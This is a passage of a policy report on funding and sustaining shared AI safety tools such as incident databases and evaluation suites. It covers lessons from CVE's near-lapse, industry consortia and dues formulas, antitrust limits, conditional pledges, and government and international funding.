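The EUVD uses CVE numbers, so it adds little confusion but would be a poor backup if CVE stopped issuing them. An independent system such as GCVE could carry on, but somebody would have to match its entries to CVE records. At ten minutes per flaw, matching the 96,000 records forecast for 2026 would take 16,000 hours, or about a year's work for eight people. If one organisation did this and published the results, the cost would be modest. Otherwise thousands of security teams would each have to do part of it, and some would make mistakes.

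Former CISA director Jen Easterly compared CVE to the Dewey Decimal System, which libraries use to classify books. She wrote that without a common catalogue, defenders waste time working out whether they are discussing the same problem, and attackers benefit from the confusion.

Laws could deepen a split. CSO Online reported early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE. Companies selling in Europe might then have to use the European number, even if few of their customers elsewhere recognised it.

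ENISA is also taking a more promising approach by seeking a larger role within CVE. It became a numbering authority in 2024 and a "Root", which recruits and supervises other authorities, in November 2025. It now wants to join CISA and MITRE at the top level. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA described a system in which organisations in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions would supervise the authorities near them. About a fifth of the numbering authorities are already European. Other governments would pay for more of the supervision, and everyone would keep using the same CVE numbers. The central catalogue would still depend on CISA's contract, so the contract could still lapse, but a lapse would do less damage.

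A new AI incident database could avoid the matching problem by using the AI Incident Database's existing numbers from the start. It could then add its own analysis, much as the NVD does with CVE records.

### A continuity plan

The table applies the lessons of CVE to a tool the size of the AI Incident Database. The reserve figure comes from the earlier cost estimate, which excludes hosting. The prices for mirrors and legal work are assumptions, as is the two-day rehearsal.

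| Measure | Terms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The payer decides on renewal six months before the money ends | None |
| Reserve | Six months of editing and code upkeep, without labelling | $82,813 once |
| Mirrors | Two outside organisations copy the records daily | $2,000 a year |
| Reserved identifiers | The successor holds 200 unused incident numbers | None |
| Named successor | A signed agreement, and a yearly two-day rehearsal for two people | $10,000 once, then $1,600 a year |

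The cheapest protection is advance notice that funding will end. MITRE's letter gave CVE's users only one day. Six months would give a maintainer time to find another payer before skilled staff left. The funding agreement should also include an option to extend it on the existing terms. CISA was able to keep CVE running with an evening's work because its contract had this option, whereas a new contract would have needed negotiation.

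The reserve should pay for the work that users can least do without. In 2025, MITRE expected the old CVE records to stay online, so the immediate danger was that nobody would assign IDs to new flaws. An incident database could keep recording new cases and postpone labeling them. If it set aside a tenth of its estimated budget, or $21,250 a year, it would have the full reserve in about four years. The private 300-task evaluation suite would need $250,000 to keep its engineers and secure machines for six months, which wouldn't cover buying new tasks or testing new models.

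Mirrors protect the existing records. The CVE programme publishes its records on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a history of changes, so anyone can keep a current copy. A red-team collection can't use public mirrors, but its owner could store an encrypted copy at a government institute and leave the key with a third organisation, which would release the key only if the owner shut down.

Reserved identifiers let others continue the numbering without creating duplicates. The security company VulnCheck set aside blocks of CVE numbers for this purpose. The blocks need to be large enough to last. At the worldwide rate forecast for 2026, 1,000 CVE numbers would last less than four days. The AI Incident Database adds only about 375 incidents a year, so 200 numbers would last it more than six months.

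The named successor should have the legal right to take over the web address, the code and the data, and its staff should have practised using them. The CVE Foundation had to introduce itself during a crisis, and one reader of KrebsOnSecurity doubted that its website was genuine. In the yearly rehearsal, the successor's staff could restore the database from a mirror, add a test incident under a reserved number and publish it without help from the usual team.

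## Setting up a fund that labs pay into voluntarily

CVE nearly stopped because it depended on a single agency's contract. A consortium spreads the cost over several organisations, which join voluntarily and pay dues or make pledges. The pooled money can then fund tools that none of them would maintain alone. But any member can leave, and in AI the members are also rivals, so competition law restricts what they may agree to. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of six companies that share information about attacks, now also runs a pooled fund.

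### Who may join

The Frontier Model Forum admits few companies. According to its *Membership* page, a company must prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publish its guidelines for evaluating their risks, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A lab somewhat behind the leader can therefore join, but a university or an insurer can't.

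Six companies can bargain more easily than sixty, as Olson expected of small groups, but everyone else who benefits pays nothing. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks by the abilities they unlock and how easily attackers could find and use them. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites outside experts to comment on the method. Developers outside the Forum can use the method without paying dues.

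MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium, has a much wider membership of more than 100 chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and universities. It grew out of MLPerf, which tests how fast computers run AI models. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a safety benchmark with about 24,000 prompts covering 12 categories of harm. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret for official tests. Other AI models judge a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot gets a grade from poor to excellent.

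Chipmakers use MLPerf scores to sell hardware, so they have a commercial reason to stay in MLCommons. A good safety grade is probably less useful for selling a product, and a lab that expects a bad grade would rather not be graded. Because MLCommons runs both kinds of test, an organisation that companies join for business reasons can also maintain a safety tool. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops common standards for AI agents, also appeals to companies commercially, because they want their agents to work with other companies' software. It sells membership at several levels and reached 305 members within a year of its launch in December 2025.

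Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three labs hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported that its membership rules were undecided and that the first assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that it will keep competitors out of standard-setting. The Straits Times (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

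A fund for public tools can avoid much of this dispute by accepting money from anyone, including AI customers and insurers. It needs strict rules only for sensitive material such as red-team collections, and those rules can limit who sees the material without limiting who joins the fund.

### How much each member pays

The Frontier Model Forum appears to charge every member company the same fee. Its tax filing for the year to June 2024, which Siviq republishes, shows exactly $2 million in dues, when it had four founding members and two that had just joined. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for fiscal 2025, when it had six members. Both totals fit a flat fee of $500,000, although the Forum does not confirm one in either document.

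A flat fee is simple, and members don't have to reveal anything about their business to calculate it. But $500,000 is trivial for Google and could be a serious expense for a small developer. A fee low enough for the smallest member to afford would also raise very little from the largest.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would hire outside assessors to test the companies' models. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that top companies each have capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million.

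The multiplication is right, since 0.05 percent of $19 billion is $9.5 million and 0.05 percent of $100 billion is $50 million. The $100 billion figure is less certain, because the proposal counts only spending related to general-purpose AI, and $100 billion is about what the largest technology companies were spending on everything, including warehouses and ordinary cloud services. If only half of it counted, the largest payment would fall to $25 million.

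Spending has risen quickly since then. The table applies the same rate to the forecasts that three companies gave investors in January and February 2026.

| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | Payment at 0.05 percent | Payment if half the spending counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $88–93 million | $44–46 million |
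| Meta | $115–135 billion | $58–68 million | $29–34 million |

At the full rate, these three companies would pay about $250 million a year, which is more than 80 times the Forum's 2025 revenue and enough to maintain over 200 private test suites of the size budgeted earlier. Koivula and Tlaie chose their rate to pay for assessments of individual models, which need far more staff than shared tools. A fund for tools alone could charge a tenth of the rate and raise about $25 million a year from the same companies.

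A formula based on capital spending fits OpenAI and Anthropic badly because they have rented much of their computing from other companies. Rent is not capital spending, so Anthropic could owe little while Amazon and Google paid for the data centres it uses. A voluntary fund could negotiate a fixed sum with each lab that rents, and review it when the lab's computing bill changes.

Labs may also offer services instead of cash. The UK government put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory in October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) put total government and company commitments at up to £300 million. But Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic's share, up to £200 million, consists of credits and access to models. A test maintainer can use credits to run models but not to pay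 engineers or question writers. In the earlier budget for a 300-task suite, computing is a sixth of the cost in a later year. A fund could therefore let members pay up to a sixth of their dues in credits and require the rest in cash.

### Who decides what to fund

The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several charitable backers, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. They promised more than $10 million, and the Forum's annual report later put the total at $12 million. The report lists the backers but not what each gave, so outsiders can't tell how much came from the labs.

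The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit independent of the companies, administered the fund at first, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work such as testing whether models could help someone make biological weapons.

The fund requested its next proposals in late 2024. In June 2025, before the fund had announced any awards from that call, Meridian said it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of representatives of its dues-paying companies, took over the fund. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it chose 11 recipients from more than 100 proposals. They received $5.2 million in November 2025, about a year after the call. The Forum described the review as rigorous but did not name the reviewers.

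The two rounds total $9.2 million, leaving at most $2.8 million of the $12 million before administrative costs. Nobody appears to have replenished the fund. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only the original backers and said the "remaining funds" would go to narrow research projects. By then Alpha-Omega, the open-source fund, had granted more than four times its starting sum.

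The sum is tiny compared with the founders' spending. Alphabet's forecast for 2026 works out to $12 million on equipment and buildings every 35 minutes. Microsoft's capital spending was $37.5 billion in the last three months of 2025. These figures don't measure the labs' total safety effort, because the labs also pay for safety work on their own models, but they show that the founders could afford to renew the fund many times over.

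Renewing the fund on the same terms would still leave a gap in funding for maintenance, because it has mostly paid for research and new tests. These include SecureBio's 322-question Virology Capabilities Test and about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats from Nemesys Insights. Someone will have to correct and replace these questions after the grants end, and funding for "narrowly-scoped research projects" seems unlikely to cover that work.

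Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Forum to start their larger fund by expanding this one. They also wanted an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and cited Meridian's original role as a precedent. Meridian's closure shows that an independent fund needs a backup administrator, though it doesn't refute the idea. The founding agreement should name that administrator and specify who holds the money during the handover. Members could approve the yearly total and the fund's general purpose, while a panel on which paying companies hold a minority of seats chooses the recipients.

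Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the fund, not the tested company, would also choose and pay each assessor. The evidence on whether pooled payment makes assessors more honest comes mostly from other industries. The plan's other rules include rotating assessors who work with a single company and giving them a protected way to report interference.

### When a member leaves

If six companies split the $1,184,060 yearly cost of the 300-task suite equally, each pays about $197,000. If one leaves and the others cover its share, each pays 20 percent more. If a second leaves, the remaining four pay 50 percent more than at the start and may consider leaving too. To prevent this, the agreement should cap each member's dues and state which work stops first when income falls. For example, maintainers could replace fewer tasks for a year, but they would still need secure machines.

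The Forum's three-year minimum gives a maintainer time to plan, but if all members join at the same time, their commitments all end at the same time. The Forum began in July 2023, so if its founders accepted the same minimum, their commitments ended in mid-2026. A new fund could start a third of its members on two-year terms, a third on three-year terms and a third on four-year terms, then make every renewal three years. No more than a third of the money would then be up for renewal in any one year. Each member should also give a year's notice before leaving and keep paying during that year.

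A company that leaves the fund should have no right to take back code, test questions or incident records it contributed. Otherwise it could damage the tool by leaving, which would give it a strong bargaining position before every renewal. It can lose access to future private attacks, but it has already seen the old ones, so its duty to keep those secret has to continue after it leaves.

### Why nuclear operators and electric utilities kept paying

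Good exit rules only slow a member's departure. Two American consortia have lasted for decades because their members had other reasons to stay.

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years, give it a confidential rating and share lessons from accidents and near misses. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. The operators feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public and regulators against all of them, and federal law also requires them to share damages that exceed one plant's insurance.

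Insurance also discourages operators from leaving INPO, since that common danger alone would not stop one from leaving and still benefiting from the others' care. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require each plant to carry substantial property insurance, so an operator who left INPO would have to find another insurer willing to cover its reactor or risk its licence.

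INPO also puts pressure on executives. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's senior management to its board, and the company's two top executives left. The regulator's shutdown order made it hard for the board to ignore INPO.

AI labs share some of the danger, because a catastrophe at one would hurt the others, but they have no equivalent insurer. Large technology companies can pay for many losses themselves, and no law makes them buy insurance for the damage a model might do. INPO is therefore a weaker precedent for a purely voluntary fund than it seems. An AI fund could copy the arrangement on a small scale if insurers gave discounts to companies that paid into it, but the discount would have to exceed the dues.

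After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, senators considered a federal agency for electricity research, funded by a tax on electricity. Utilities set up the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972 as an alternative they could control. Most of them were local monopolies at the time, and state regulators generally let them recover their EPRI dues through customers' bills. The threat of a federal agency helped to create EPRI, but cost recovery probably did more to keep utilities paying once Congress had lost interest.

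The arrangement weakened in the 1990s, when governments opened electricity markets to competition. Utilities looked for costs to cut, and research that also helped competitors was an obvious choice. EPRI responded by letting members buy individual programmes instead of paying for all of them. This keeps members who want only one programme, but it also lets members free-ride again by funding only the research they need and leaving others to pay for the common work. An AI fund that let labs choose their projects would probably raise plenty of money for new cyber tests and little for correcting old ones.

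AI labs have competed from the start, so they resemble the utilities of the 1990s more than those of 1972. They do face a political threat of their own. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the voluntary safety accord that labs signed in September 2026 legally binding. But the threat is uncertain. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic initially wanted federal oversight for their planned standards body, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

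INPO and EPRI are also both consortia that survived, and there are fewer accounts of those that collapsed early. These two cases can suggest what holds a consortium together, but they can't show how often consortia succeed.

### What rivals may agree

American competition law does not stop rivals from sharing the cost of safety tests. Courts usually judge such a project by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat agreements to fix prices or divide up customers as illegal whatever the reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for joint research ventures that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. Anyone who wins an antitrust suit against such a venture can normally recover only their actual losses, not three times as much.

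A fund's antitrust risk is fairly low when it pays for test questions, maintains code and publishes results that all developers can use. The risk rises if members agree not to release a model until it reaches a certain score, because that affects when products reach customers. It also rises if they refuse to work with non-members, or write a standard that only their own models can meet. Such an agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to prevent unsafe work.

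In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about a riskier arrangement, in which AI companies agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts, who are anonymous in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), mostly opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law. If most of them think current law can handle coordinated slowdowns, it can probably handle a joint budget for tests. But one warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

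Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill. The founders of a fund for shared tools don't need to wait for such an exemption. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

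If each lab's dues depend on its AI spending or computing use, rivals could work out one another's plans from the bills. An outside accountant should collect the figures and calculate each payment, and each member should see only its own bill and the total. Lawyers should also attend meetings and keep discussion to the agenda. Legal help is expensive for a small organisation. The Forum spent $202,278 on legal fees in its first year, almost a fifth of its spending, according to its tax filing, which doesn't separate competition advice from other legal work.

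### Pledges that bind only when others sign

A lab may be willing to pay its share but afraid of being the only one that does. A conditional pledge deals with this fear because the lab owes nothing unless enough others also sign. Economists call this an assurance contract, and crowdfunding sites use it when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

The four-lab model from the first section shows when a voluntary fund works. In that model, lab A pays $10 million and the others pay nothing, but $20 million would be best for the group. The table compares two ways to split the $20 million, in millions of dollars, if the pledge binds only when all four labs sign.

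| Lab | Pays now | Dues in proportion to value | Change in net gain | A says yes to more | Change in net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | +6.9 | 15 | +1.9 |
| B | 0 | 6 | −1.8 | 3 | +1.2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | −0.9 | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

B, C and D would refuse to sign a pledge that set dues in proportion to value, even though such dues look fair. They already get $10 million worth of tools for free, and the second $10 million isn't worth what they would have to pay. The pledge succeeds only if A keeps paying its original $10 million and all four labs split the extra $10 million. A might resent paying three quarters of the bill for half of the benefit, but it would still be $1.9 million better off than before.

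The number of signatures required matters as much as the price. Suppose the second set of dues took effect when any three labs signed. If B expected the others to sign, it could save $3 million by staying out and lose only about $1 million in benefit from the smaller fund. Every lab can reason this way, and if two of them wait, the pledge fails.

Requiring all four signatures removes the temptation to wait, but it gives each lab a veto. D could demand to pay nothing, or refuse for reasons unrelated to money. A dollar threshold works better here. If the pledges take effect at $19.5 million, the fund can proceed without D but not without A, B or C. D could then benefit without paying, but that would cost the others only the $500,000 D would have contributed.

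The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used a threshold of this kind. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Russia's ratification became essential, which gave Russia great bargaining power. The treaty did not take effect until 2005. An AI fund with two or three very large payers would run the same risk, so its founders should get those companies' agreement before announcing a threshold.

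In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a way to encourage early signatures. An organiser promises a small payment to everyone who signs if the total pledged falls short of the threshold, so a lab that signs gains something either way. A charity could offer each of the four labs $100,000 on these terms and would pay nothing if the fund reached its threshold. A lab that expects the fund to fail might sign only to collect the payment, but it would have to honour its pledge if enough others signed.

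Conditional pledges also fail when nobody can check whether a signatory has paid, as with the staff that companies promised after Log4Shell. Each signatory should deposit its first year's cash with an independent holder, who releases it to the fund when the total reaches the threshold and returns it if the deadline passes first. The same condition can apply to every renewal, so that the labs don't go back to waiting for one another when the first terms end.

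## Paying from government budgets

A government can pay for shared safety infrastructure that labs have no reason to buy, even together. In the four-lab model, this was the increase in spending from $20 million to $40 million a year. The public gets half of the benefit, so taxpayers have a reason to contribute. Their money usually comes through appropriations, which are sums that a legislature sets aside for a purpose. Most appropriations last for a limited time, but tools need maintenance for much longer.

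### Agencies, grants, contracts and prizes

The most direct way for a government to fund a tool is to have an agency's own staff build and maintain it. The staff can fix a bug on the day someone reports it, and ministers keep control, but ministers can also give the staff other work.

A grant pays an outside team to carry out its own proposal. The team decides most of the details, and the money usually ends with the project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme at the UK AI Security Institute, with grants of up to £200,000. The largest grant would cover less than three months of maintenance for the 300-task suite budgeted earlier in this report. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency leaves a similar funding gap when it pays for improvements but not the upkeep that follows.

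Under a contract, the government buys a service it has specified. It can set response times and require the contractor to replace old test questions, so contracts suit routine maintenance better than grants do. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models. But contracts lapse if nobody renews them, as CVE's nearly did in April 2025.

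Prizes pay for a result, whoever achieves it. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA awarded $8.5 million to three teams whose AI systems found and repaired flaws in open-source software. The finalists agreed to publish their systems, but a prize doesn't oblige the winner to maintain the entry. A government could use prizes or grants to get a new test suite built, then sign a multi-year contract for its upkeep.

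### What three governments pay for

The UK, the US and the EU each have a public body that studies or oversees advanced AI.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Enough money for about 40 people (estimate) | Over 125 in 2025 |
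| Work that others can use | Inspect and other open-source testing tools | Published evaluations, including some of Chinese models | A code of practice for developers |
| Access to models | Labs give it voluntarily | Labs give it voluntarily | The Commission can demand it |

The UK AI Security Institute's £66 million cash budget understates what it has available for testing, because it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. But the £66 million covers the whole institute, including confidential work for ministers, and the institute doesn't separately report what it spends on tools for others.

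The institute's best-known tool is Inspect, the free software that Inspect Evals runs on. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer. A tester can swap in a new model without changing the rest, and another tester can reproduce the result. Because the code is open source, others could continue from the last version if the institute stopped working on it.

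An agency with a large public budget won't necessarily fund every tool it helped to launch. Arcadia Impact appealed for $50,000 to keep Inspect Evals staffed, about as much as the institute now receives every five hours.

CAISI has much less money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, also counts $5 million from a $10 million federal technology fund loan that CAISI is spending over two years. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000, including overheads, so the combined $15 million would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

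The Trump administration has asked Congress for a large increase in CAISI's funding in 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the request at $27 million, with 34 new posts for AI work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it includes about $1 million of adjustments to existing costs.

Congress hasn't decided on CAISI's increase. The 2027 fiscal year began in October, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and bar them from starting new programmes, so CAISI can't count on the increase when it hires.

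A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. That amount is a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it at a House Science Committee meeting because nobody yet knew the right figure. At the same meeting, the committee approved H.R. 9333, which would have NIST run a flaw database without new money.

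To estimate how much funding CAISI needs, IFP priced the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. IFP estimates that a minimal version of this work would cost $26 million a year and that all of the tasks would cost $84 million. The larger sum is close to the £66 million that the UK institute already gets. IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million if it matched the UK as a share of total government spending, but this looks too high. British public spending is about £1.3 trillion and US federal spending is about $7 trillion, so the equivalent US figure would be roughly $355 million.

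A more serious problem is that IFP's estimate assumes CAISI's tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could move to other work once they have built them. FrontierMath's hardest section lasted 14 months. If CAISI's tests become outdated at a similar rate, CAISI will have to keep most of those engineers working on them.

The EU AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024, is mainly a regulator. In July 2025 it published a code of practice for general-purpose models, and developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code describes what labs should test for, but somebody else still has to write and maintain the tests.

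### When governments change priorities

The British and American institutes both began in 2023 as AI safety institutes, and their governments renamed them in 2025. The UK government described its change that February as a "reset", with a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties to the national security community. The British institute kept Inspect and its research on whether AI systems behave as intended.

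The American change went further. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. A public test suite could serve several of these aims, but none commits CAISI to maintaining one. CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. Chris Fall became director after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out within four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

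On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which moved an important part of AI testing towards the security agencies. The order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing and makes all of this subject to available appropriations.

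A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. If the Journal is right, the instruction contradicted the administration's budget request, which included $5 million for CAISI to research and publish evaluations of frontier models.

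Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. CAISI may still do much of the technical work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, because so much of the government's expertise is there.

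Governments have good reason to classify some of this material. A realistic test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains information that attackers could use, and a published test soon leaks into training data. Publishing scores and methods is less risky, so a government could keep the tasks secret and still report what it measured, how it ran the test and how each model performed, much as Gray Swan does.

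An official can stop an agency's next report with one instruction, but can't recall software that thousands of people have already copied. Funders should consider this difference when they partner with public agencies. Maintainers who depend on an agency's tools should keep copies and the legal right to continue developing them. Copies can't replace future test results, so maintainers who depend on an agency's yearly tests need a second source.

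### Does public money bring in private money?

The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, uses public and private money to pay for research into making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* confirms both figures and gives its grant as $7.5 million. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

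The fund began with about £15 million, and its public leadership did not prevent OpenAI from adding a large grant. OpenAI's account suggests that it joined because the institute had already collected proposals and had experts review them, so OpenAI could pay for more of the good ones without building a selection process. It says that its grant gave it no influence over which projects were chosen. The first round supported 60 projects at an average of about £450,000 each, and OpenAI's money would cover about 12 of them.

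That is evidence that private money added to the round, though most of the evidence comes from the donor. It doesn't rule out that OpenAI would otherwise have given the same sum to another research fund, or that the British government would have paid for the extra projects itself. Neither announcement breaks down the £27 million into public and private money, so outsiders can't calculate how much private money each public pound attracted.

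The fund's rounds remained irregular even after it grew. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. Researchers can apply elsewhere between rounds, but the maintainer of a test suite has engineers to pay every month and would have to let them go.

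The terms of a public contribution matter as much as its size. In the four-lab model, an unconditional gift of $10 million would only replace what lab A already pays.

Suppose the government instead matches the labs' payments dollar for dollar. Each dollar from lab A then buys two dollars' worth of tools, so an extra dollar is worth 2 × 10/G to A, and A keeps paying until G reaches 20. A and the government each pay $10 million. The table also shows a match of three public dollars for each lab dollar. The last column compares each outcome with no public funding, in millions of dollars, using the public's weight of 20 from the first section.

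| Government's offer | Government pays | Lab A pays | Total for tools | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A gift of $10 million | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| One dollar for each lab dollar | 10 | 10 | 20 | +3.9 |
| Three dollars for each lab dollar | 30 | 10 | 40 | −2.3 |

The most generous match produces the best total for everyone, but taxpayers pay $30 million for a gain of $27.7 million, while the labs gain the same amount without spending more. Real labs would respond less exactly than this. A match also works only if the government can check that lab money is new, because a lab could otherwise relabel spending it had already planned.

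### The case for taxpayers, and the case against

The public's share of the benefit justifies some public spending. The most common objection, which the table also supports, is that taxpayers who pay for safety tools subsidise some of the richest companies in the world. Amazon alone expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments in 2026, more than 2,000 times the UK institute's yearly funding.

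One reply is that the public also needs tests that labs would never choose to buy, because a lab gains little from a tool that lets a hospital or a journalist check its claims. Governments can fund those tests first and charge labs for private services, such as running a secret test on an unreleased model. As a similar stopgap within government, IFP suggests that other agencies buy evaluation work from CAISI.

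Governments can also get access that a charity can't. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to let it evaluate the model. That power comes from the law rather than the funding. The UK institute relies on agreements with labs, and the June order kept access voluntary in the United States. A lab could refuse a test in either country, although refusing a government is harder than refusing a nonprofit.

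A second advantage is the government's knowledge of weapons. Someone who writes a test of whether an AI model will help with nuclear or biological weapons needs to know which details are dangerous, and much of that information is secret. IFP expects CAISI to build such tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The case for public funding is probably strongest for these tests, because no consortium of companies could replace the government's part.

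Plenty of evidence supports the objection about changing priorities. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and contradictory aims undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts both the British and American institutes as failures of continuity. That judgment is too harsh on the British institute, which still has £66 million a year and maintains its tools. It is partly right about the American one, CAISI, which kept testing models but lost its original purpose in less than two years.

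Private institutions aren't necessarily safer from closure. Wallsten also points to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the university closed in 2024 even though donors were still willing to fund it.

### Sharing the cost among countries

The British government pays for Inspect, and American labs use it for free. A finance minister looking for savings will eventually ask why other countries don't contribute.

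One way to divide the cost is for each country to support its own researchers, as in the Alignment Project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that a Canadian research institute put $1 million into four Canadian projects, each worth up to $165,000 a year. Politicians can easily defend this spending because the money stays in their own country. The approach works less well for a shared tool, because countries would pay for their own additions but not for the common upkeep.

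Fixed shares would solve that. In 2024 the network of government AI safety institutes had 11 members, counting the EU AI Office. If they split the $1,184,060 yearly cost of the 300-task suite equally, each would pay about $108,000, which even the smallest member could afford. If one left, the others would each pay 10 percent more. For sums this small, equal shares are safer than shares based on the size of each member's economy, though the latter sound fairer. With shares based on economic size, the United States would owe nearly half, and its departure would almost double everyone else's payments.

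Money is therefore a minor obstacle to sharing a test suite. It is harder to agree on who may see the secret questions and whether a member can block publication of a bad score for one of its own companies.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a stronger arrangement. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would grow out of the network of institutes. It would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and check whether countries enforce common safety rules. A second agreement would stop countries without certified rules from importing advanced AI chips. Access to chips would be a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because a country that stayed outside would lose something it badly wants.

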